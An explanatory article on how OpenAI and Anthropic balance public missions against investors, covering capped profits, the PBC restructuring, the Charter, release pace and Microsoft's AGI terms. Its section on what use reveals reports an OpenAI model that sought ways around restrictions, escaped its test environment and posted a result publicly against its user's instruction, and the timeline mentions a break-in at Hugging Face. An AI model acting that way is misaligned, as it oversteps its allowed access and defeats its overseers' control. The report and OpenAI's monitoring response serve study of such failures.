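# AI labs with a public mission and their investors: disputes over the pace of release and the meaning of AGI

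## Why AI labs with a public mission depend on investors

Some of the companies that build the most capable AI systems began with a promise to serve the public, then took very large sums from investors who expect a return. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, started in 2015 as a nonprofit. Former OpenAI employees started Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, in 2021 as a for-profit company with a public purpose written into its founding documents. Both companies are working towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive work, and both have paid for their growth largely with investors' money. Their staff, backers and critics disagree about how soon a new model should reach the public, who may hold it back, and at what point AGI has arrived.

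OpenAI's history explains most of the background, partly because a lawsuit has put so many of its founders' emails in the open.

### Why donations fell short

A lab trains a model by running an enormous number of calculations on specialised chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), and needs more chips to run the finished model for its users. This computing power, known as "compute", is the main reason that frontier AI, meaning the most capable current systems, costs so much.

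OpenAI's founders underestimated how much money they would need. In 2015 they announced $1 billion in funding commitments, but according to *OpenAI and Elon Musk* (OpenAI, 2024), the nonprofit raised less than $45 million from Musk, its co-chair, and more than $90 million from other donors.

OpenAI revised its view of the cost in 2017, while training a program to play the video game Dota 2. Ilya Sutskever, then a leading researcher there, wrote that June that 95% of progress came from being able to run big experiments quickly, and that the smallest competitive cluster of machines had grown by a factor of 10 to 100. In July he asked to go from 600 GPUs to 5,000, which would cost up to $12 million for equipment and another $5–6 million to run over the next year. Donors could have covered that, but it was less clear that they could cover later spending on hardware, which Sutskever expected to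 grow exponentially each year, though he thought that less than $10 billion of hardware might be enough to reach AGI.

OpenAI (2024) published these emails in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit* as part of its defence against Musk's lawsuit, so the selection is partisan. But the two sides agree on the central point. Musk's lawyers wrote in a court filing, which OpenAI later quoted, that the founders had become concerned in 2017 that charitable donations could not pay for AGI.

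The nonprofit soon missed much smaller targets too. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, testified at the trial of Musk's suit that OpenAI had hoped to raise $100 million in 2018 and got just under $50 million, according to The Verge's *Musk suspended his quarterly donations in 2017*. Greg Brockman, another founder, had told Musk in January 2018 that reputable people who believed AGI might arrive within ten years had some appetite for donating but a "very large appetite" for investing. By December 2018 Musk, who had left the board, was telling his former colleagues that even several hundred million dollars would not be enough: "This needs billions per year immediately or forget it."

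The earlier estimate of billions proved too low. Altman testified that OpenAI has raised about $175 billion in investment, according to The Verge's *OpenAI has raised “approximately $175 billion” in investment, Altman says* (2026). Sutskever's $10 billion is not directly comparable because it covered only hardware. Altman also said that after ChatGPT the company needed compute for both research and the models the public was using. So some of the need for capital comes from running a mass-market product, and a lab that sold less would need less capital. OpenAI has always answered that a small lab would have no influence. Its founding principles include the claim that it "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to affect how society handles AGI.

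### The capped-profit company

A nonprofit can sell things and pay salaries, but it has no owners and cannot distribute profits to shareholders, so it has nothing to offer an investor. To solve this, OpenAI announced in March 2019 a second entity, OpenAI LP, that could take investment while the nonprofit stayed in charge. OpenAI (2019) called it a "capped-profit" company.

"Nonprofit control" meant that the nonprofit's board governed the company. Only a minority of board members could hold a financial stake in the company, and only members without a stake could vote on decisions where investors' interests and the mission might conflict, including payouts. In an ordinary company, directors owe a fiduciary duty, a legal obligation to act loyally and carefully for someone else's benefit, to the corporation and its shareholders. OpenAI LP's primary fiduciary duty was instead to the aims of the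 OpenAI Charter, the statement of principles that OpenAI had published a year earlier. Investors and employees signed papers accepting that this duty came first, even if they lost their whole stake.

OpenAI capped returns for its first round of investors at 100 times the money they put in, with anything above that going to the nonprofit. As TechCrunch noted at the time, a $10 million stake could return at most $1 billion. If the stake generated $3 billion, the investor would keep $1 billion and the nonprofit would get the other $2 billion. If it generated $300 million, the investor would keep all of it, a thirtyfold gain that would delight most venture capitalists.

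So the 100-times cap left ordinary commercial incentives unchanged and only determined who would own an extraordinary windfall, of the kind that might follow from AGI. Later investors each negotiated their own, tighter caps, and by 2021 Altman was describing the multiple as "single digits now", according to the post *Info on OpenAI’s “profit cap”*. At a hypothetical cap of five times, the same $10 million stake would stop paying at $50 million, so the cap would start to matter if the company were very successful, even without an extraordinary windfall.

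### The public benefit corporation

In October 2025 OpenAI replaced the capped-profit company with a public benefit corporation (PBC) and removed the cap. A PBC is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose. It can issue ordinary shares, and its legal form doesn't limit their returns. Musk had registered a PBC as a possible vehicle for OpenAI in September 2017, before his talks with the other founders collapsed.

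Anthropic is a PBC, and so was Musk's company xAI when Fortune (2025) compared the three. OpenAI differed in keeping a nonprofit board in control. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which set out the conditions on which the state would not object to the change, the nonprofit alone appoints the PBC's directors, and the PBC's mission must be identical to the nonprofit's. (At Anthropic a separate body of trustees with no financial stake, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, generally elects a majority of directors.)

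The legal form alone therefore settles little. The word "balance" leaves directors a lot of discretion, and how they use it depends on who appoints them and who can remove them.

### The Charter and the promise to stop competing

In its April 2018 Charter, OpenAI states that its mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, and defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". It also says that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". Humanity cannot sue, so this duty has force only through the legal duties of OpenAI's directors and through the state officials who supervise charities.

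In its Charter, OpenAI worried that the last stage of AGI development might become a competition with no time for safety precautions. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" that project. It left the details to case-by-case agreements, but gave "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger.

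This term is remarkable for investors because, read literally, it commits OpenAI to stop competing when winning would be worth the most. In 2019 OpenAI confirmed that it would merge with such a project even if investors received nothing. But the term is easy to avoid, because OpenAI itself judges whether a rival is value-aligned and whether that rival's chance of success is above one in two. OpenAI would never have to stop if it judged that none of its competitors were value-aligned.

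Formally, the promise still seems to stand. The software developer Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, found that the Charter had not changed since at least March 2019, and it was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026. The agreement with California requires the PBC to publish the Charter and describes it as the principles that the PBC "will use to execute the Mission".

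On 26 April 2026, however, OpenAI published five new principles: democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. Euronews (2026) compared the two documents and noticed that the new one no longer mentions stepping aside for another project. The nearest equivalent in *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) is an expectation that OpenAI will at times need to collaborate with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. This is a real but vague commitment to caution, and a company can collaborate on safety while still competing.

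OpenAI has not withdrawn the Charter or said how it fits with the five new principles, which its policy agenda of June 2026 named as the ones that guide its work (OpenAI, 2026). In September, Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of the restructuring, was still asking OpenAI to confirm that the promise holds and explain how it would carry it out. In 2018 the founders had written about competition chiefly as a danger. In November 2026, Altman and Brockman wrote in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that from a commercial perspective competition drives progress and helps to prevent a concentration of power, though they also set out national and human perspectives. Most likely, the promise still formally stands and nobody outside OpenAI knows whether anyone there is planning to keep it.

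### How investors can press a lab

Investors have four main ways to influence what a lab does, and only one of them involves a vote.

Votes and board seats are the most direct way for investors to influence a lab. In September 2017 Musk proposed that the first round of investors in a for-profit OpenAI appoint four directors. Most of that round would be his, so he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company". Sutskever and Brockman refused, saying this gave him a path to absolute control over AGI. OpenAI's current rules are meant to prevent investors from gaining control this way. Its public benefit corporation needs the nonprofit's written approval before it creates new shares that carry a vote on directors, with a narrow exception for one existing class.

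A lab also depends on whoever supplies its computing power. In December 2018 Altman told Musk that he was working on a deal to move OpenAI's computing from Google to Microsoft, and in July 2019 Microsoft also became an investor. A company that both invests in a lab and supplies its computing power, here called a commercial partner, has influence even without a board seat, because the lab cannot train its next model or serve the current one without machines that the partner controls.

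Licence and exclusivity terms decide who may sell the lab's work. The 2019 deal made Microsoft OpenAI's preferred partner for commercialising its pre-AGI technology. Brockman told Fortune (2019) that OpenAI had "the option but not the obligation" to license any technology, and would refuse where licensing ran against the mission. By October 2025, however, Microsoft held exclusive rights to OpenAI's intellectual property until AGI, and in April 2026 the companies replaced these with a non-exclusive licence that runs through 2032, as Willison documents. A partner that has built products on a lab's models has an interest in getting the next model.

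The last channel of investor influence is the next funding round or share sale. According to The Fletcher School at Tufts University, OpenAI was in talks in early February 2026 with the Japanese investor SoftBank for another $30 billion, and stood to receive up to $60 billion more from Amazon, Nvidia and Microsoft combined. Investors don't have to threaten anything, because managers who will need tens of billions of dollars next year know what new investors want to see. A stock market listing, which OpenAI is reportedly planning for 2027 or sooner, would add public shareholders to the investors whose wishes managers have to consider.

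Altman has argued that a lab can choose its backers. He told reporters in May 2025 that plenty of investors liked the business but did not care about the mission, and that he was "happy not to have their money", as Fortune reported. Turning investors away is easier when many others want to invest. Returning to donations would not end a lab's dependence on its funders either. When the 2017 talks broke down, Musk, then a donor with no shares, told the others that he would stop funding OpenAI until they made a firm commitment to stay.

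Pressure also comes from inside the labs, because employees who hold equity gain from a high valuation just as investors do. In the same exchange, Sutskever and Brockman admitted that they had not objected sooner to Musk's demand for control because they were thinking of their own financial return, two or three years off.

### Pace and the meaning of AGI

These pressures bear on two questions that people often run together.

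One dispute is over how fast to release models. It comes up with every new model, as labs weigh what tests have found, what rivals are releasing, and how much revenue a delay would cost. The question is older than OpenAI. In November 2015, before the launch, Altman planned to write into the bylaws that releasing any technology that might compromise humanity's safety would require the board's consent. A delay would have cost almost nothing then. As late as March 2019, OpenAI said it would concentrate on research and leave commercial products for later, and in July 2019 it said that building a product would mean changing its focus. Once a lab depends on product revenue and the investment that growth attracts, each delay costs it money, and its commercial partners share the cost.

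The other question is what counts as AGI. AGI is a threshold that a lab might cross only once, and its definition matters because people have attached consequences to crossing it. The Charter's promise to assist a rival depends on how near that rival is to AGI. Some of Microsoft's rights under its agreements with OpenAI were also tied to AGI until April 2026. The phrase "most economically valuable work" may be clear enough for a mission statement, but it is too vague for two companies with opposed interests because it doesn't specify which jobs count or who decides.

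Views on how fast to release models can differ from views on when to declare AGI. A commercial partner whose licence ends at AGI would like models released early but AGI declared late. A lab that wants to be free of the licence has a reason to declare AGI early, even if it releases its models cautiously. Someone worried about safety might want slow releases and have no view on what counts as AGI.

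### Timeline

- **December 2015:** OpenAI launches as a nonprofit.
- **April 2018:** OpenAI publishes its Charter.
- **March 2019:** OpenAI creates its capped-profit company under the nonprofit's control.
- **July 2019:** Microsoft invests in OpenAI and becomes its preferred commercial partner.
- **2021:** Former OpenAI employees found Anthropic.
- **November 2022:** OpenAI releases ChatGPT.
- **November 2023:** OpenAI's nonprofit board dismisses Altman, who returns within days.
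- **October 2025:** OpenAI's for-profit arm becomes a PBC, and OpenAI and Microsoft revise their agreement.
- **April 2026:** OpenAI publishes its five new principles, and the next day it and Microsoft drop the terms that depended on AGI.
- **July 2026:** OpenAI discloses that its models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

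## The case for a mission that can overrule investors

One response to these pressures is to give people who own no part of the company the final say on releases, and to tell investors so before they invest. Altman expressed the idea in 2017, when OpenAI was still purely a nonprofit: "we don't ever want to be making decisions to benefit shareholders". He has changed OpenAI's structure twice since then, and his critics now quote the remark, as Not for Private Gain's *An Open Letter* (2025) does.

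### Harm to outsiders

The argument starts from who is harmed when a release goes wrong. The company and its owners receive the revenue from a release, but if the model helps someone make a weapon or shut down a hospital's computers, most of the victims will be neither customers nor shareholders of the lab. OpenAI has itself warned that AGI would bring "serious risk of misuse, drastic accidents, and societal disruption".

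A customer pays for what an AI model does for him, but the price leaves out the harm it might do to other people, which economists call an externality. Lawsuits can make a company pay for some of that harm, but only up to the amount the company has.

Suppose a release would earn the owners $2 billion but had a 1% chance of doing $500 billion of damage to other people. The expected damage is $5 billion, so on these figures the release is a bad idea. But if the company is worth $100 billion, the owners can lose no more than that. Their expected loss is $1 billion, so they can expect to gain $1 billion from the release, even if the courts work perfectly.

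Someone with no money at stake should be able to delay a release. Settling this in advance is fairer because investors can read the terms, ask for a lower price or keep their money, while nobody offers terms to the people at risk. Investors who accepted the possibility of being overruled have no grievance when it happens, as they would if they had expected ordinary treatment. Their agreement doesn't guarantee that they will go along with the decision. OpenAI's investors had signed such terms, and Microsoft still moved to hire Altman within days of his dismissal in November 2023.

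The weakest step in the argument is the claim about who gains from a release. Users gain too, and a patient whom a withheld model would have helped is also an outsider without a vote. The argument therefore supports giving the decision to someone who can weigh both sides impartially, but not refusing releases by default.

### OpenAI's warning to its investors

OpenAI's early leaders wrote this reasoning into their first investment documents. When OpenAI announced its capped-profit company in March 2019, it mentioned that its investor paperwork began with text in big purple boxes. *Board Control of a Charity's Subsidiaries* (Aprill, Loui and Horwitz, 2024) reproduces that text. Under these terms, the nonprofit's duty to the mission ranks above any duty to earn money, investors may never see a profit, and the nonprofit may put all the cash back into research without owing investors anything.

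The better-known warning, that investors would be wise to view their money "in the spirit of a donation", isn't in the purple box and is harder to date. Aprill and colleagues quote it from the operating agreement of another subsidiary, in which Microsoft held a minority stake. They also quote the agreement's remark that "it may be difficult to know what role money will play" after AGI.

But the sentence seems to be older than the 2019 announcement. Courthouse News' *Musk testimony continues in OpenAI fight* reports that a version was the bold headline on a summary of terms Altman had sent Musk. The court's 2026 *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* records that Altman sent Musk a draft term sheet on 31 August 2018, which is probably the same document. In March 2019 Altman wrote to him again, saying investors "should never expect a profit".

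OpenAI clearly warned investors to think of their money as a donation, but it is less clear that they believed it. Musk testified that he read the headline and skipped the fine print. His money manager, Jared Birchall, did review the term sheet, and thought that "a for-profit asking for donations wasn't realistic". Microsoft's first $1 billion, in July 2019, bought rights to as much as $20 billion of profit, which donors do not normally receive. An investor could reasonably have taken the warning to mean only that the investment was high risk. Fortune (2025) pointed out that investors also got no vote on management decisions, which was a more concrete concession.

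### Capped returns and the Windfall Clause

A right to refuse a release doesn't determine who gets the money when a release succeeds, so many people who want the mission to come first also want to limit investors' returns and give the excess to the public, which carried the risk. Altman gave the reason for a limit in 2020, when he said that if OpenAI succeeded, it might "capture the light cone of all future value in the universe" (roughly, everything that anyone could ever reach), and that this was "for sure not okay for one group of investors to have".

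OpenAI, for example, capped its investors' profits. In principle, a cap makes a refusal easier to accept, because an investor near the cap has little to gain from more growth. But OpenAI's investors were far from their caps. According to the court's order, they would have collected more than $250 billion before the nonprofit received its residual share. Microsoft's later investments, $2 billion in 2021 and $10 billion in 2023, had tighter caps of six times the amount invested. However, the 2023 cap was due to grow by 20% a year from January 2025, which would have doubled it in about four years.

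*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) proposed a pledge that any AI company could sign. The company promises to donate part of its profits if they ever become very large relative to the world economy, and it makes this promise while such profits are still a remote prospect. It owes nothing on annual profits up to 0.1% of gross world product (the value of everything the world produces in a year), 1% on the portion between 0.1% and 1%, 20% on the portion between 1% and 10%, and 50% on anything higher. World output is now somewhat above $100 trillion, so donations would start at a little over $100 billion of annual profit.

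Their example is a company that earns $5 trillion in 2060, when they assume world output is $268 trillion:

- The first $268 billion of profit is below the 0.1% line, so the company owes nothing on it.
- The next $2,412 billion takes it to the 1% line. At a rate of 1%, it owes $24.12 billion.
- The remaining $2,320 billion is in the 20% bracket, which adds $464 billion.

The company would give away a total of $488.12 billion a year, a little under 10% of its profit. That is a large sum, but a modest share for a company whose profits would be nearly 2% of world output.

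Signing early makes the pledge cheap. O'Keefe and colleagues estimate that for a company with a 1% chance of ever reaching such profits, the expected cost today is about $650 million, compared with the $414 million that the most generous corporate donor gave in 2015. They think signing early also makes the pledge lawful, because American courts judge directors by how a decision looked when they made it. They compare the pledge to the stock options that Facebook granted Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, the year investors valued the company at $100 million. He eventually made over $5.3 billion on them before tax, which would have been absurd pay for running a company of that size, but nobody could have known in 2005 that the options would be worth so much.

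No leading lab is publicly known to have signed the Clause. OpenAI's caps were the closest equivalent, and OpenAI dropped them in 2025, long before it had profits for them to apply to. O'Keefe and colleagues had worried that companies would escape through contractual loopholes or clever accounting. OpenAI's experience suggests that companies can more simply renegotiate the promise once investors object.

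Even a watertight pledge to share profits would not change who decides whether to release a model. O'Keefe and colleagues were thinking mostly of unemployment and inequality, and money does help someone who has lost a job. But it cannot help someone whom the model has helped to kill, so protection against physical dangers has to come from the right to refuse release.

### "Not For Private Gain"

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed that its new public benefit corporation should "run and control" the business. The nonprofit would hold shares and fund charitable work in health care, education and science. In an April 2025 letter, opponents asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee OpenAI as a charity, to stop the plan. Ten signatories had worked at OpenAI. The others included law professors, the Nobel-winning economists Oliver Hart and Joseph Stiglitz, and the AI pioneer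 Geoffrey Hinton.

The signatories based their case on a goal that OpenAI's founders had stated themselves. Brockman said in 2019 that "our goal isn't to be the ones to build it", but to make sure that AGI goes well for the world. The signatories argued that if building AGI is only a means to that goal, no price can compensate the nonprofit for giving up control over how OpenAI builds it. They compared the plan to a charity for nuclear safety selling its control of the Manhattan Project in 1943 so that it could do good works elsewhere.

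They also asked who could enforce the mission in court. A charity's directors owe a duty to its purpose, and an attorney general can enforce it. In an ordinary public benefit corporation, only shareholders can sue over how directors balance profit against the public benefit. Shareholders usually want more profit, so their right to sue does little to protect the public.

The signatories say in a footnote that OpenAI committed itself to a higher standard, benefited from doing so, and should not be free to drop it under the pressure it was meant to resist. They don't claim that a commercial company could never build AGI responsibly. Feldman, Foulds and Pan go further in *Can Generative AI be Egalitarian?* (2025), arguing that for-profit companies must by definition put returns first. That is too strong as a statement of law, since a PBC's directors have to balance returns with its public mission,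 and their evidence is limited to case studies of OpenAI and Google. The signatories' narrower claim is easier to defend, but it gives no reason to hold a lab that never made such a commitment to the same standard.

In May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all. The attorneys general then negotiated 20 concessions before they agreed, in October, not to object. Not for Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) compares the outcome with the earlier plan. On the letter's main demands, it came out like this:

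| Demand in April 2025 | Outcome in October 2025 |
|---|---|
| The mission comes before profit and before winning the race | Only in safety and security decisions |
| Attorneys general can enforce the duty to the mission | Yes, over the nonprofit's remaining powers and the 20 concessions |
| Investors' profits stay capped | No |
| OpenAI keeps its promise to stop competing with and assist a careful rival | Yes, in the Charter, but not in the company's certificate of incorporation |
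| AGI belongs to the nonprofit | No |

The first row matters most for release decisions. On safety and security questions, the company's directors may consider only the mission, and a committee of the nonprofit's board can halt a release even if the model is within OpenAI's own risk thresholds. This is very close to the right to refuse a release that the argument requires. Not for Private Gain called the result a substantial improvement on the original plan but still contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission. It also criticized the rule for not explicitly covering other conflicts, such as lobbying.

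The nonprofit, however, has a financial stake of its own. It received shares worth about $130 billion, 26% of the company, plus a warrant for more shares if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not for Private Gain raised the concern that this could bias the committee towards speed. At the time, all but one of the nonprofit's directors also sat on the company's board. Unlike ordinary shareholders, the committee members don't keep the gains, which go to charitable work. Still, a foundation that can fund more medical research if OpenAI grows quickly has a well-meaning motive for approving a model's release.

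### If investors fund someone else

Letting a mission overrule investors can cost them money. Someone who thinks a board may block a lucrative release will pay less for the shares or back a rival whose board has no such power. If enough investors do this, the careful lab falls behind and a less careful one sets the pace. Outsiders may then end up worse off than if nobody had promised them anything. O'Keefe and colleagues saw the same danger for their pledge, so they made it a design requirement that companies that sign can still compete with those that don't.

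OpenAI has defended itself with a version of this objection. In a court filing that Not for Private Gain quotes, it complained that every significant competitor could offer conventional shares, and said that investors in its latest rounds had insisted on ways out if it failed to simplify its capital structure. The October 2024 round, which valued OpenAI at $157 billion, reportedly gave it two years to restructure before the money turned into debt, according to Feldman and colleagues. In May 2025, OpenAI told California's attorney general that it had changed its structure to pursue its mission amid "intense competition from for-profit companies who are focused on private gain" (OpenAI, 2025).

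The signatories reply that the structure was supposed to require sacrifices. Staying ahead of rivals serves the mission only if humanity is better off with OpenAI in the lead, and the best reason to think so was that OpenAI, unlike its competitors, had a legal duty to put humanity first. If OpenAI gave up that duty to stay ahead, it would remove the reason for wanting it to lead. To address the risk that a Chinese company builds AGI first, they suggest that OpenAI could lend its computing power and staff to another American lab.

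This is a good reply to OpenAI's argument for restructuring, and the funding record partly supports it. Microsoft committed $13 billion between 2019 and 2023 under capped returns and without a vote on management. In October 2025 OpenAI gave up the caps but kept a power to halt releases, and a few months later it was discussing tens of billions of dollars in new investment. So investors seem to have minded the caps more than the power to halt releases, and that power alone doesn't make a lab impossible to fund. But investors may accept it because they don't expect anyone to use it. If so, it doesn't make raising money harder, but it may not protect anyone.

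The reply is much weaker on the problem of rivals. If OpenAI holds back a dangerous model and a competitor releases an equivalent one a month later, outsiders have gained a month. That month could be valuable if someone uses it to fix software or prepare a defence, and a lab with a long lead could give them more time. But helping another lab solves the problem only if that lab is careful too, and whatever OpenAI's investors accepted, however clearly it warned them, does not bind its competitors.

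## The case for early release and settled investor rights

Many lab leaders argue that if less careful companies are going to build AGI anyway, a careful lab should stay level with them or ahead, and it can only afford that by releasing products people pay for. Commercial partners want early releases because they sell the models. They also want rights that don't end when a lab announces AGI.

### Iterative deployment

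Before it came to favour early release, OpenAI initially withheld GPT-2, an early language model, for fear of malicious uses. In *How we think about safety and alignment*, OpenAI explains that it then expected AGI to arrive as a sudden jump from systems that solve toy problems to systems that change the world. A lab that expects such a jump can only practise for it, by treating today's models with more caution than they seem to need.

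OpenAI now sees the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. OpenAI reasons that if each model is only somewhat more capable than the last, the way to make the next one safe is to learn from the current one. On this view, "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". Under a policy it calls "iterative deployment", OpenAI releases successive models early to find out how they fail and how people misuse them, to give society time to adapt, and to bring people the benefits sooner.

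The argument for early release works best for dangers that grow gradually. If a lab releases a model that makes fraud slightly easier, banks can improve their checks while the losses are small. But if the lab withholds three generations of models and releases the fourth, banks have to deal with a much more capable tool without having practiced on the earlier ones.

The case for early release is weaker if a new model can do something dangerous that no earlier model could do. OpenAI partly accepts this, since it describes insights from earlier models as "useful but not definitive for future systems". Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, called OpenAI's document strong given its assumptions, but strongly disagreed with several of them.

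### What use reveals that tests miss

OpenAI's best evidence comes from a model that it had not released. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that was designed to work on its own for very long periods and had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. OpenAI gave staff limited access to it and monitored its actions. Earlier models usually stopped when they ran into a restriction, but this one often kept looking for a way around it. In one case it got out of its restricted environment and posted a result on a public website, although its user had told it to share the result only inside the company. OpenAI's existing tests had not detected this kind of behaviour.

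OpenAI paused access and turned the incidents into new tests. It trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks, and added a monitor that looks at the whole sequence of actions, because each step can look harmless alone. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions. OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low-severity. It then restored limited access, and had seen no serious circumvention in the several weeks before it published.

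This is good evidence that real use reveals faults that tests miss, but much weaker evidence for public release, because the use was internal. A lab could learn the same lessons by having its own staff work with a model for months before selling it. Pausing was also easy, since no customers depended on the model.

Developers learn some things from public release that they can't learn from internal use. Employees are unlikely to use a model to defraud pensioners, and watching them won't show how schools or employers will adapt. But the public bears the resulting harm. OpenAI mentions some options between internal use and full public release, such as giving access only to trusted users, or releasing tools that an AI has developed instead of the AI itself.

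According to Fortune (2025), Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, objected that the company's reasoning subtly favours releasing models unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. If release counts as a safety measure, only the people who want to wait have to justify themselves.

OpenAI can reply that its rules put the burden of proof on the lab when the danger is serious. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, it does not deploy a model that reaches a "High" capability threshold until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. If a model reaches the "Critical" threshold, OpenAI requires safeguards during development too, even if it does not plan to release the model.

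That is a reasonable answer for dangers that OpenAI knows how to test for. But OpenAI argues for iterative deployment on the grounds that no fixed set of tests can cover every behaviour, and the same gaps make tests less reliable for deciding whether a model is ready. So Brundage's objection still applies to dangers that nobody thought to test for.

### Why a careful lab wants to be at the frontier

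Anthropic set out its reasons for building the technology it warns about in *Core views on AI safety* (2023). It argued that safety research needs frontier models because:

- The most serious problems may only appear in systems close to human level.
- Some safety methods only work with large models. One example is "debate", in which AI systems argue with each other to help a human judge their answers.
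- Researchers need to see how safety methods hold up as models grow.
- If large models turn out to be very dangerous, researchers will probably need large models to prove it.

Anthropic added that ordinary customer access to another company's models is not enough, because some of the research involves changing how a model learns or studying its internal workings. The lab therefore has to develop models itself.

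A frontier lab may also influence how other companies behave. OpenAI says its Preparedness Framework helped inspire the safety commitments that 16 leading labs signed at a global summit. Companies probably copy a successful competitor's rules more readily than an academic's proposals, though these commitments were voluntary and OpenAI is judging its own influence.

None of this shows that a lab has to sell its models. Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and chose to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. Sales matter to the research because they help pay for it. Donors could not cover OpenAI's costs even in 2018, and a lab with growing revenue can buy more computing power and attract more investment.

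However, selling more doesn't automatically give a lab more computing power for safety research, because customers use computing power as well as pay for it. In September 2026 OpenAI temporarily stopped new sign-ups for its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan because demand for its Astra model was straining capacity, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026).

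The need for revenue also changes what the people at the lab want. In his note *Anthropic - Core Views on AI Safety*, Matuschak complained that Anthropic had not discussed the incentives of its founders, funders or employees, who would all face enormous pressure to accelerate. He thought that if Anthropic believed they would resist, it needed to explain at length why. Anthropic had written that its concerns about speeding up AI shaped its corporate governance and partnerships. Those might help people resist the pressure, but that statement did not explain how.

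### Slowing rivals or speeding them up

Anthropic recognised that safety-motivated research might speed up the deployment of dangerous technology. It said that, as precautions, it generally did not publish work on making models more capable and waited to release Claude until the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

Anthropic held Claude back, but the public did not wait long for a chatbot, because OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. In a passage quoted by kouteiheika, a sceptical Hacker News commenter, Anthropic describes its strategy as a "calculated bet" that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused labs at the frontier than to leave it to developers who care less about safety. ChatGPT's release supports the premise that powerful AI is coming regardless. But it also counts against the hope that a careful lab can slow others by example,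 since Anthropic's restraint did not stop OpenAI from going ahead.

Some evidence also suggests that a lab's advances help its competitors. The result that OpenAI's model posted without permission was a better training method for a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI quickly withdrew it, but other participants had already seen it. Six successive record-breaking entries cited it, lowering the record from 3,030 steps to 2,890. One came from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which another company was testing on the contest. The method was a small technical trick, and a commercial release usually reveals much less about how a lab trained its model, but the episode shows how fast others can build on an advance they can see.

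Even when a lab publishes nothing, rivals can learn from its success what is possible and what customers will pay for. If competition drives progress, as Altman and Brockman argue, another strong competitor, however careful, should speed up the whole field.

The best reply is that which labs lead matters more than a modest change in speed. If a careful lab brings AGI forward by six months but also finds a reliable way to detect deception in AI models, and its rivals adopt it, the world might well be safer overall. Whether this is a good trade depends on how much the lab speeds things up and whether rivals use its safety work, and Anthropic's essay has no estimate of either. Matuschak also asked why other labs would take notice of Anthropic's research.

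Any lab that believes it is more careful than its rivals can also use this argument to justify keeping up with them indefinitely, and its rivals can do the same. The evidence supports the narrower claim that some safety research needs frontier models. It doesn't show that a careful lab slows its rivals down, and such a lab probably speeds them up to some extent.

### What Microsoft invested and what it needed

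The partners argue that a company building products on a lab's models has to spend money years before it knows how well those products will sell. It can plan around a licence that ends on a known date, but planning is much harder when the licence ends on an undefined event, especially if the lab gets to declare that the event has happened.

Suppose, for example, that a partner could spend $10 billion building products that would bring in $2.5 billion a year for as long as it has the licence. If the licence lasts six years, the partner takes in $15 billion and the investment is worthwhile. But if the licence has a one-in-five chance of ending at the end of each year, the partner's expected income over the same six years is about $9.2 billion, and it should not build the products.

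Until October 2025, OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI. Microsoft was reportedly worried that OpenAI would declare AGI prematurely on the strength of one high-performing model (Nolan, 2025, *As OpenAI restructures, Microsoft locks in long-term gains*). This risk was worse than ordinary business uncertainty because OpenAI had a financial interest in the decision.

Microsoft's *Form 10-K* (2026), its annual report to American regulators, shows how much it had at stake by the end of June 2026:

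| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Total funding committed to OpenAI | $13.0 billion |
| Part of that already paid | $11.9 billion |
| Share of OpenAI | About 25% |
| Revenue from OpenAI in the past year, including revenue-sharing payments | $24.1 billion |
| Future leases not yet begun, mainly for data centres | $329.1 billion |

In return, Microsoft has the right to use OpenAI's intellectual property, including its models, in its own products. Microsoft (2026) reported that by the spring its entire AI business was earning revenue at a rate of more than $37 billion a year. In the annual report, it warned shareholders that it was investing ahead of "fully developed revenue streams", and that changes to its contracts or to its access to other companies' technology could make its AI products less competitive.

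When OpenAI and Microsoft removed the terms that depended on AGI in April 2026, they gave much the same reason. OpenAI (2026) said the new agreement would bring "greater predictability" and so strengthen both companies' ability to build and run AI platforms at scale. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress".

### Is certainty worth what it costs?

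The planning argument is stronger for products than for data centres. If Microsoft lost its rights to OpenAI's models, it could still rent the machines to other customers, or to OpenAI itself. Microsoft's licence ends in 2032, but some of its data-centre leases will not begin until its 2033 financial year and some run for up to 20 years, so it can't be relying on that licence alone to fill those buildings.

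Products are harder to move to other models, because Microsoft has designed them around particular ones and promised customers that the products will keep working. Still, Microsoft has alternatives even here. Nolan reports that by October 2025 it was already offering Anthropic's Claude in some of its office software.

Microsoft also invested despite the uncertainty, committing the full $13 billion while its rights still depended on AGI. The risk probably seemed small in 2019, when AGI looked remote, and grew as the models improved and Microsoft built more products on them. This explains why Microsoft wanted new terms, but it doesn't give the public a reason to support them.

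Critics can fairly say that the uncertainty had a purpose. OpenAI's early terms were meant to keep the most powerful technology out of a commercial partner's hands, and Microsoft knew this when it signed them. OpenAI gave up that protection when it gave Microsoft certainty, because Microsoft's licence now runs through 2032 even if AGI arrives before then.

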